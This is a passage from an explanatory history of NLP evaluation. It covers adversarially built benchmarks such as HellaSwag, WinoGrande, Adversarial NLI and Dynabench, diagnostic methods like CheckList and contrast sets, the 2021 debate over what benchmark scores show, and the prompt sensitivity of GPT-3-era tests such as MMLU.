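On HellaSwag's final 70,000 questions, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. Models not used in the filtering did even worse, and SWAG's former leader scored 33.3%. A side experiment used a weaker filter, the smaller BERT-Base, and BERT-Large then scored 63% on the WikiHow questions. Extrapolating from the models of 2019, Zellers and colleagues estimated that human-level accuracy on HellaSwag would take a billion hours of training on one graphics processor, or over 100,000 years, unless algorithms improved. They advised researchers to build a replacement once HellaSwag was solved, using the best models available at that point. Later tests also selected questions that models failed, including Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written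 test released in 2025.

### Dropping the easy items

When people write the whole question, software has no spare answers to swap in, but it can discard questions that are too easy. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) did this with pronoun puzzles modeled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 puzzles that experts had written in near-identical pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The pairs are meant to keep models from relying on word association, since both sentences use nearly the same words but have different answers. Even so, models had reached about 90% accuracy on a variant of the challenge.

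Crowd workers wrote 77,000 such questions, of which 53,000 passed a check by other workers. The filtering algorithm, AFLite, then did the following:

1. It trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 questions and threw those away. RoBERTa converted each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers.
2. It trained 64 simple linear classifiers on these lists, each on a random 10,000 questions, and had each one predict the answers to the rest.
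3. It scored every question by the share of these predictions that were right. If 40 classifiers predicted a question's answer and 32 were right, the score was 0.8.
4. It removed the 500 highest-scoring questions, provided they scored at least 0.75, and started again from step 2. It stopped when fewer than 500 qualified.

This left 12,282 questions. In one pair that AFLite flagged, a monkey "loved" playing with some balls and "ignored" some blocks, and the model has to say which of the two toys he found exciting. The twin sentence replaces "exciting" with "dull". A model can solve both by matching "exciting" with "loved" and "dull" with "ignored". In a pair that AFLite kept, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more in the other.

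RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, compared with 94.0% for people. It had trained on 40,938 questions, most of which the filter had rejected for the test. When it trained only on the 9,248 questions that survived the filter, it scored no better than chance, but when it trained on about 10,000 unfiltered questions, it scored 74.7%. Training on the rejected questions evidently helped it answer the hard ones, so the rejected questions can't have contained only useless cues.

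AFLite filtered each sentence separately, so it often dropped one member of a pair and kept the other, which removed the safeguard that pairing provides. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) objects that many of the surviving sentences do not meet the original rules and are not really Winograd schemas.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied the same algorithm to SNLI. It cut the dataset from about 550,000 pairs to 182,000, and the leading model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. They also used the misleading pairs in HANS to test whether training on the filtered pairs makes a better model. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 88% to 94% on pairs that share all their words, from 28% to 46% on those that copy an unbroken run of words, and from 22% to 39% on those that copy a whole phrase or clause. On most other tests the gains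 were small, and on a few the results were slightly worse.

### A writer, a checker and a model

A filter can only choose among failures that are already in its pool, whereas a person can go looking for new ones. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowd workers to do so. One round of their procedure has four steps:

1. A writer receives a passage and one of the three inference labels, and writes a hypothesis that deserves this label but that the model will get wrong.
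2. The model answers at once, and the writer sees how much probability it gave each label. If the model was right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. Two other people check the label of every hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third settles disagreements.
4. Confirmed errors supply the round's test set. Other confirmed errors, together with the attempts that failed to fool the model, become training data for a new model, which the writers face in the next round.

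In one item from the third round, the passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neutral". The writer guessed that the word "believed" caused the error.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writers faced | BERT-Large | several RoBERTa models | several RoBERTa models |
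| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Confirmed model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The confirmed error rate is the share of all collected hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check. It more than halved after the first round, and writers needed nearly twice as many tries. The small rise in the third round came with the new kinds of passage, since on Wikipedia alone the rate fell again, to 6.9%. By this measure the models were improving. The test scores, in per cent, look very different:

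| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MultiNLI (faced in round 1) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT, adding rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| RoBERTa, standard data and round 1 (faced in round 2) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa, standard data and rounds 1 and 2 (faced in round 3) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| RoBERTa, standard data and all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

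Guessing would score 33%. BERT scored zero because the first test set contains only items that it got wrong. In the later rounds, each attempt went to one of several RoBERTa models, picked at random, so these models scored above zero. Their scores were still well below chance because the writers had found weaknesses that the models shared.

Retraining helped BERT much more with the weaknesses writers had already found than with the ones they found next. After training on the first two rounds, BERT did far better on both but remained at chance on the third, even though that round had been collected without BERT. Scores also depended on how closely the items targeted a particular model. A RoBERTa model with the same training data as the first-round BERT scored 47.6% on round 1, where BERT scored zero, although the two were only 1.3 points apart on SNLI. In 2021, researchers disputed whether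 such scores were a fair way to compare models.

Unlike SNLI's makers, Nie and colleagues used some writers' items only in the test set. The best-trained RoBERTa scored 49.7% on those items, four points below its overall score, so learning individual writers' habits still helped the model, but not very much.

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a public website where anyone could try to fool a current model and see its answer immediately. The site opened with four tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. They wanted to judge models mainly by how often people fool them, rather than by their scores on a fixed test set. They argued that worst-case performance matters more than average accuracy for systems people will rely on in critical settings.

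The tasks also tested ways to collect such data. For sentiment, writers produced more varied sentences when they edited one from a real review than when they started from nothing. For hate speech, the team hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers, and retrained the model after each of four rounds. For a fourth round of inference items, writers tried to fool two models with different designs at once, so that the items would be less tailored to one model's weaknesses.

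### Tests for one named behaviour

A low score on HellaSwag or Adversarial NLI leaves open what exactly the model cannot do. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a remedy from software engineering, where developers write small tests for each function of a program. Their method, CheckList, is a grid. Its rows are behaviours such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and its columns are three kinds of test:

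- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces "I didn't love the food" and many variants, all of them negative. Google's commercial sentiment service failed 76.4% of these.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline. Google's answers changed in 20.8% of cases.
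- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. When the testers added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets, Google's service rated 34.6% of them as more positive.

Microsoft's and Amazon's services had similar trouble. All three failed at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Such gaps had not shown up in ordinary accuracy scores. BERT was right on 91.5% of the sentences containing negation in a standard set of film reviews, yet it failed 84.8% of the plane sentences. On Quora question pairs, where BERT had beaten Nangia and Bowman's crowd workers, it almost always treated asking whether it is unhealthy to eat after 10pm as the same question as asking about eating before 10pm.

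CheckList helped people who already tested their models carefully. In a five-hour session, Microsoft's sentiment team found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate trial, 18 practitioners each spent two hours testing a BERT model. Those without help found 2.2 significant bugs on average, compared with 5.5 for those with a list of behaviours to test and 6.2 for those who also had templates.

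Ribeiro and colleagues called the rows of the grid "capabilities". Each capability was only one expected behaviour, and they measured it by the failure rate on sentences made to test it. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, credit this work with popularising the term, and define a capability as a fine-grained specification of how a model should behave. To test whether such measurements have predictive value, they trained BERT 100 times on reviews of household goods, producing 100 models with similar accuracy on those reviews. Scores on eight behaviours, such as handling "not" or "but", significantly improved predictions of how the models would do on other kinds of review in five cases out of ten.

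Templates produce rather artificial sentences. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead started from real test items and had experts change each one just enough to change the right answer. One original reads "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", and the model has to say which event came first. The expert replaced "once" with "before", which reverses the order. Such small edits leave most of the accidental cues in place, so a model that relies on them will give the same answer to both versions.

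An original together with its edited versions forms a contrast set. Besides ordinary accuracy, Gardner and colleagues report consistency, which is the share of sets on which the model gets every item right, including the original. They built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading model on each. Four of the results, in per cent:

| Dataset and task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
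|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES, order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

To check whether the edited items were simply harder, team members answered items their colleagues had edited, drawn from four of the ten datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points on the same four datasets.

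The experts worked without looking at a model's answers, because choosing items that one model got wrong would have tied the test to that model. They accepted that a contrast set can prove a model's rule wrong somewhere near an item but can't prove it right, since nobody can write out every possible edit. CheckList has the same limit.

### How the tests aged

Models have since caught up with people on HellaSwag and come close on WinoGrande. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, 0.3 points below the human score, four years after the forecast that reaching human performance would take 100,000 years on one processor. On WinoGrande, where people scored 94.0%, a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2% by the time of *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which concluded that the score reflected little progress in common-sense reasoning. *WinoWhat* (2025) collects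 later results for general-purpose language models: 80.2% for the largest Llama 2, 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B, and 87.5% for GPT-4, which received only a few solved examples in its input. Models improved more slowly on Adversarial NLI at first. In 2021, models that scored over 90% on SNLI still scored about 50% on the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, and GPT-3, given a few examples, scored barely above chance.

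A rising score doesn't show whether a test has stopped being adversarial, because that depends on how people do on the same items. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure of this, AdvScore. It starts from item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together:

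$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\gamma_j(\beta_i - \theta_j))$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that test-taker $i$, a person or a model, answers question $j$ correctly. $\beta_i$ is the test-taker's skill, $\theta_j$ the question's difficulty, and $\gamma_j$ how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when skill equals difficulty. The score of a question is then

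$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j)$$

The margin $\mu_j$ is the probability that a typical above-average person answers correctly minus the probability that a typical above-average model does. Disagreement among the most skilled people, $\delta_j$, lowers the score of ambiguous questions, and $\kappa_j$ raises the score of questions that reveal more about skill. Only $\mu_j$ can be negative, so a score below zero means models are now more likely than people to answer the question correctly. A dataset's score is the average of its questions' scores.

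The method needs answers from many individual people, and Sung and colleagues applied it to four question sets, none of them among those described above:

| Dataset | Content | AdvScore in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | trivia by expert writers | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | quiz questions | 0.13 |
| FM2 | claims to check as true or false | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | questions that combine two facts | −0.21 |

TrickMe had the highest score against the models of 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. FM2 and Bamboogle have scored below zero since 2022. When asked in Bamboogle who directed the highest-grossing film, a human respondent wrote "No idea" and GPT-4 answered James Cameron.

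AdvQA declined least, although it is the newest set and Sung and colleagues made it themselves. Its writers worked in 2023 with live feedback from small, already dated models, yet their questions were still difficult for GPT-4. When asked to name the president of the country that the second letter of BRICS stands for, GPT-4 answered "Russia". Sung and colleagues attribute the set's quality to experienced trivia writers and to editors and players who removed flawed questions, leaving 182 of the original 399.

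## The 2021 dispute over what these scores show

By 2021, researchers broadly agreed that models with near-human benchmark scores still failed on simple examples, but they disagreed about the remedy. The team behind Dynabench wanted people to keep writing examples to fool the newest models, so that the tests would change as the models did. Samuel Bowman, who had worked on SNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and George Dahl of Google thought researchers could repair fixed tests. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues objected that the field was treating scores on fixed tests as measures of general ability, which they thought no dataset could measure.

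### The case for tests that keep changing

When GLUE appeared in 2018, its creators judged that existing methods could not solve it. Kiela and colleagues took the rapid saturation of GLUE and SuperGLUE as evidence that fixed tests become outdated too quickly to guide research. They also considered the scores misleading, because unintended patterns in the tests made them easier than the tasks they were meant to measure. By the confirmed error rate, the measure they preferred, models still failed on 35% of the examples collected for sentiment analysis, a task some researchers considered solved.

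The hate speech task provides some evidence that the method improves models. The error rate fell over four rounds, and the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate suite of diagnostic tests, which was higher than any score reported in the HateCheck paper.

An error rate of this kind depends on who attacks the model and how hard they try. Kiela and colleagues caution that their rates for different tasks may not be comparable, because the interfaces and models differed. A changing test also makes it hard to compare models over time. Kiela and colleagues reply that translation researchers had long accepted yearly test sets whose scores cannot be compared across years, and they advise scoring each model on all past rounds and on good fixed tests. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for AI systems that act in physical or simulated surroundings,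 still names comparability as the challenge for changing tests and recommends keeping snapshots of each version.

The method also costs more. Writing and checking an Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI, and the price is likely to rise as models become harder to fool. Kiela and colleagues hoped that each example would be more useful to researchers and that the tests would last longer.

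### Four criteria for a fixed test

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accepted most of this diagnosis but rejected the remedy of collecting a model's failures, which they called "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They argued that a large enough ordinary sample with reliable labels can still distinguish between good models, and that a set of failures can leave out much of the task or contain wrong labels. They proposed four criteria for benchmarks and believed that no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all of them.

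The first criterion is validity, meaning that a clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task. The items must cover the full range of language in the domain and have few enough artefacts that a model cannot approach human scores by exploiting them. Bowman and Dahl saw a weakness in every usual source of items. Questions that people ask an existing product reflect what they think it can answer. Experts tend to write items about the phenomena they study, and crowd workers produce many repetitive, easy items. Adversarial selection removes easy items, but it can also remove every item that tests a required skill if the reference model already has that skill.

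Second, labels must be reliable. Adding annotators can correct careless mistakes, but some disagreements are legitimate. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would probably say no, but some regulators have said yes. Bowman and Dahl also cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that 20% of items across several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. A model trained on many labels for such items can learn which answer the majority tends to give, whereas a person reports their own judgement. The model can then beat the human score without understanding the sentences any better.

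Third, a test needs statistical power, meaning it must be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, as does raising it from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect the first improvement, and that detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many.

The exact ratio depends on how often the two models differ. Suppose exactly one of them is right on a share $\delta$ of the items, and their true accuracies differ by $d$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs roughly

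$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\delta}{d^2}$$

items. With $\delta$ at 5% and $d$ at one point, that is about 3,900. Shrinking $d$ to 0.1 points multiplies $n$ by a hundred if $\delta$ stays the same. But it cannot stay at 5%, since models with error rates of 2% and 1.9% can differ on at most 3.9% of items. If $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to the errors, to 0.5%, the test needs about 39,000 items, or ten times as many. The hundredfold figure is therefore pessimistic, but even 39,000 items is more than four times the size of SQuAD's test set.

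Many benchmarks were too small to detect even larger differences reliably. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that several GLUE tasks had too few test items to support most attempted comparisons with the leading models. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 simple inference items, with ten labels each, would cost over $1 million.

The fourth criterion is that a benchmark should not reward social bias. Everyday text contains biased associations, such as linking professions more strongly with typically white male names than with typically Black female names, and a model can gain points by reproducing them. If two models are otherwise equal, the benchmark should favour the one that does not make such associations. Bowman and Dahl recommend reporting separate bias tests alongside the main score. SuperGLUE already required developers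 to run a gender bias test, but most papers left out the result.

### How the better model can score lower

Bowman and Dahl also objected that a model can top an adversarial leaderboard by making different errors from the reference model, even if it does not make fewer. An invented example shows how. Take 1,000 candidate questions and keep the 100 that model A gets wrong:

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Errors on the 100 kept | Accuracy on the 100 kept |
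|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| B | 100 | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| C | 80 | 92% | 80 | 20% |

C answers 20 of the questions that A missed and makes no new mistakes. B is no more accurate than A, but its errors are unrelated to A's, so it fails 10% of the kept questions, the same rate as on the whole pool. The filtered test contains all 80 of C's errors but only 10 of B's, because B's other 90 errors are on questions that A got right. C, the most accurate of the three models, therefore scores 20% on the filtered test, while B scores 90%.

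A model's score on the filtered set is the share of the questions A got wrong that it answers correctly, so its answers to the other 900 questions do not count. Bowman and Dahl point out that developers could exploit this by training on data A never saw, so that their model makes its mistakes on other questions.

Live attacks avoid the problem if people attack each model separately. People who searched the whole pool would find 100 errors for A, 100 for B and 80 for C, correctly ranking C first. Bowman and Dahl accept such contests, which compare how hard it is to find valid failures of several systems, as an occasional supplement to ordinary tests. Their objection therefore applies more to fixed collections of one model's errors, such as the first round of Adversarial NLI, than to the error rate that Dynabench's designers wanted to use.

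### Eighteen reference models

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of reference model matters in practice. They used 18 pretrained models, from a small relative of BERT to large versions of DeBERTa, and four datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. Each model served in turn as the reference model for AFLite, the filtering algorithm behind WinoGrande. They changed the algorithm so that the classifiers that decided which items to drop were not trained on any test items. They then evaluated separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered test.

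Stronger reference models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa, and guessing would give about 33%. The ranking of models also changed with the reference model, particularly on the two inference datasets. On the common-sense tests, better models still tended to rank higher. Some of the changes in rank are due to chance, because a few items can move a model several places when nearly all models score between 35% and 45%.

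Chance does not explain the penalty for the reference model. When models were evaluated on a test filtered with the same pretrained model they were built on, nearly all of them fell in the ranking, typically by several places, and none rose. This happened even though they had been fine-tuned separately from the version used for filtering.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty in test sets written by people. RoBERTa-Large, the architecture that writers tried to fool in the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, scored markedly below chance on both rounds. Most other models scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models scored above it. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for filtering because this part of the study covers only two reference models.

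Filtering also favoured items with disputed labels. Average agreement among annotators fell from 88.5% on the full MultiNLI set to 73.2% on the items left after filtering with the strongest reference model, and from 88.1% to 73.2% on SNLI. Such items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but ordinary accuracy is calculated as if each had one right answer. Bowman and Dahl's second criterion is meant to prevent this problem.

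### Training on questions meant to fool a model

Dynabench's designers hoped that adversarial examples would also make better training data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning crowd workers to three groups. One group tried to write questions that would fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model present. Each group wrote five questions on each of the same 10,000 passages, which were the openings of Wikipedia articles. Workers earned $0.75 per passage, plus $0.15 for each question that fooled a model. In total, 741 workers wrote over 150,000 questions. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' questions can be attributed to the presence of a model.

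From these, the team built training sets of about 11,300 questions each, matched passage by passage. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, another a random selection of questions written against BERT whether or not they had succeeded, and a third ordinary questions. These are the exact-match scores of RoBERTa after training on each:

| Test | Fooled BERT | Written against BERT | Ordinary |
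|---|---|---|---|
| Questions collected to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

The first two tests also used adversarially collected questions, and adversarial training improved results on them but worsened results on the other three. The pattern was the same for BERT. Training it on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside datasets than training it on questions it had answered incorrectly. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, its exact-match score was 35.1 with ordinary training questions and 23.5 with adversarial ones. The gap was smaller on some datasets when the team added the new questions to an existing training set instead of using them alone.

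Questions that had fooled BERT usually made worse training data than the random selection, probably because workers avoided the kinds of questions BERT answered well. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 of those written against BERT and 50 of those that fooled it. Bowman and Dahl had warned about this loss of coverage.

Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round of collection, and more rounds might restore the coverage. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected inference examples over 20 rounds, using only ten passages so that models could improve quickly. They compared examples written without a model, against a fixed model, and against a model retrained after every round. They tested the resulting models on about 1,000 items that researchers had written without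 a model. Training on examples written without a model gave the best results over the first four rounds, but after 20 rounds the model trained on examples written against the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on examples written without a model. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. On HANS and MultiNLI, however, all three kinds of training data gave comparable results.

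In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) give theoretical reasons to expect such gains to run out. They assume that developers can always reach an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the current data and that annotators then find and add all of the model's remaining errors. If the starting data resemble the target well enough, a majority vote of the first three models has an error on the order of $\epsilon^2$, so an error of 10% might fall to about 1%. After that there is no general guarantee of progress, because a model trained on new failures can lose what earlier models had learned. Wrong labels also hinder progress, because a model that answers a mislabelled item correctly counts as having failed it, and such items therefore accumulate in the data. These are worst-case results, so they are compatible with the improvements that Wallace and colleagues saw after the third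 round.

### Old failures cited as current limits

Bowman considers absolute scores on adversarially collected tests meaningless as measures of capability. If a model makes any errors at all, someone can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Someone could build such a test for a careful human annotator too, since even careful annotators sometimes disagree with the majority label. Bowman leaves open whether adversarially collected tests can fairly compare models.

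A second mistake is to cite the failures of old or weak models as limits of all models. Bowman's example is an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, which cited Jia and Liang's 2017 results to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". Pretrained models had done much better on the same items by 2019. Such delays are common. Bowman sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. On SuperGLUE's Winograd puzzles, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, which works in much the same way, scored 96%.

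Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. One of his concerns is that a company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust critics who say the system does not understand language, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias.

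### Whether any dataset can measure general ability

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji and colleagues make the opposite charge, that people were claiming too much from successes. The title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They compare GLUE and ImageNet to this museum. They accept that such benchmarks are useful, but argue that a finite collection of items, gathered by particular people in a particular context, cannot represent understanding of language or images in general.

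In their view, the common task framework suited speech recognition and translation because these were practical, bounded tasks, so a test only had to reflect their practical use. "Language understanding" has no such boundary. GLUE's makers collected 30 task proposals from colleagues and chose among them based on licensing, data format, room for improvement and other practical considerations, rather than a theory of language understanding. The tasks were all in English and largely left out how people convey more than their words literally mean. ImageNet had similar gaps, with about 45% of its images coming from the United States and 1% from China.

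Companies used benchmark results to make broad claims. When DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context and investigating broader abilities by other means, such as audits, error analysis and removing parts of a system to see what they contribute.

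The stronger criticism of GLUE is that its nine tasks are not a sample from any defined population of language tasks. Its finite size is a weaker objection, because a finite sample can support conclusions about a much larger population, as 1,000 film reviews can for other reviews from the same source. Researchers could define a population of language tasks and sample from it, although people would disagree about what belongs in it.

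Test scores could also support a broader interpretation if they predicted performance on other tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) recommends measuring how success on an intelligence benchmark relates to success on a range of real-world tasks. The test would not have to include those tasks. This is probably the best answer to the museum comparison, but it requires evidence that the broad claims for GLUE lacked. Models that did better on SQuAD had also done better on Jia and Liang's altered items, but that result relates scores on two tests and does not show how well either predicts performance on real-world tasks.

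Bowman and Dahl had conceded that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark faithfully measures an abstract task. But they argued that researchers can only evaluate models on concrete data, and so must make the connection between benchmark and task as strong as they can. The audits and test suites that Raji and colleagues prefer are finite too. Their advantage is that people usually draw narrower conclusions from them.

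Both parts of the criticism have persisted. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that benchmarks of "general" performance often hide cultural bias and disputes over what counts as a right answer. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that no set of benchmarks can demonstrate generality, partly because a correct answer can have many causes besides general intelligence. A single score cannot identify its cause, but researchers can test rival explanations one at a time, as Niven and Kao did when they added negated claims to the argument test and BERT's accuracy fell to chance. These controls rule out only the explanations researchers think to test.

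## Prompted models and tests named after abilities, 2020 to 2023

Most of the models in the 2021 dispute had learned each task from thousands of labelled examples from the same collection as the test items. OpenAI had already shown that a model could take such tests without this training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, then left the parameters fixed and described each task in the model's input, or prompt.

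### A test without a training set

In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. To get a translation, the tester might write several English sentences with their French versions and then one English sentence alone. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in GPT-3's context window, and drew them at random from the task's training set. They also tested GPT-3 with a single example (one-shot) and with only an instruction (zero-shot).

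"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, gives three reasons to avoid fine-tuning. The first is that fine-tuning needs a large labelled dataset for every new task. The second is that people can learn most language tasks from a brief instruction or a few examples. The third is that fine-tuning lets a model learn the unintended cues in a narrow dataset. The paper cites Gururangan and colleagues and Niven and Kao as evidence that a fine-tuned model's human-level score may exaggerate its ability. A model that sees 50 examples has much less chance to learn such cues than one that trains on 500,000, although it may still rely on cues common in ordinary text.

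GPT-3 sometimes beat systems built for the task and sometimes fell far short. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Test | Best earlier system | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 68.0 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag, likely endings | 85.6 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 68.0 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | 44.5 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |

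A fine-tuned model's test score estimates its accuracy on new data from the source it was fine-tuned on. GPT-3 was not fine-tuned on trivia questions or story endings. But if the test questions are independent of its training text, a score of 71% on TriviaQA still predicts about 71% on further TriviaQA questions with the same kind of prompt. This condition fails when the training data contains test questions or answers, a problem called contamination.

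Prompting also changes what a score measures. In the tests Schlangen described, the benchmark supplied both the training data and the test, but a prompted model, like a person taking an exam, uses what it learned elsewhere. Its score is therefore evidence about abilities it already had or could acquire from a few examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it saw in training.

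### The prompt as part of the test

A prompted score belongs to a model and a prompt together. It can be written as

$$\hat{A}(f, \pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(\pi(x_i)) = y_i]$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_i$ a question and $y_i$ its correct answer. This is ordinary accuracy over $n$ questions except for $\pi$, which turns a question into a prompt by adding instructions, solved examples and a layout for the options. A different $\pi$ can change the score even if the model and the questions stay the same.

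LAMBADA was an early case in which the format of the prompt changed the score. The right answer is always a single word, but the passage alone doesn't indicate that the sentence should end there. Brown and colleagues therefore rewrote the items as sentences with a blank and showed GPT-3 several completed ones. This raised GPT-3's accuracy by ten percentage points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20.

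Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, found a much larger effect with OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta. When they presented each HellaSwag ending in a separate prompt, without solved examples, OPT got 79.1% right and was one of the most accurate models. When they listed all four endings together, after five solved examples, its score fell to 30.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best format also differed between models. Using the same format for all of them therefore favours some, while choosing the best format for each means the tests are no longer quite the same.

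A 2024 study by Gupta and colleagues, cited in *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), found that rearranging the answer options can lower accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that MMLU scores varied by 4 to 5 points across 24 styles of prompt. By comparison, the standard error for a model that gets 86% of MMLU's 14,079 test questions right is only 0.3 points. Adding questions would reduce the standard error but not the variation between prompts.

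A low score may therefore mean that the tester chose an unsuitable prompt. Evaluating a model came to include elicitation, the use of prompts, tools, examples and computing budget to bring out the model's best performance. But one of the 26 language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) called the search for good prompts pseudoscience.

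### Fifty-seven subjects in one test

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of the knowledge that models acquire in pretraining. Its 15,908 multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing and graduate admission exams. In one law question, a salesman ignores a sign forbidding salesmen and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. The model has to decide whether he can recover damages and why.

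The prompt names the subject, gives up to five questions with their answers, and ends with a new question. The model's answer is taken to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it assigns the highest probability. The overall score is the share of all questions the model answers correctly.

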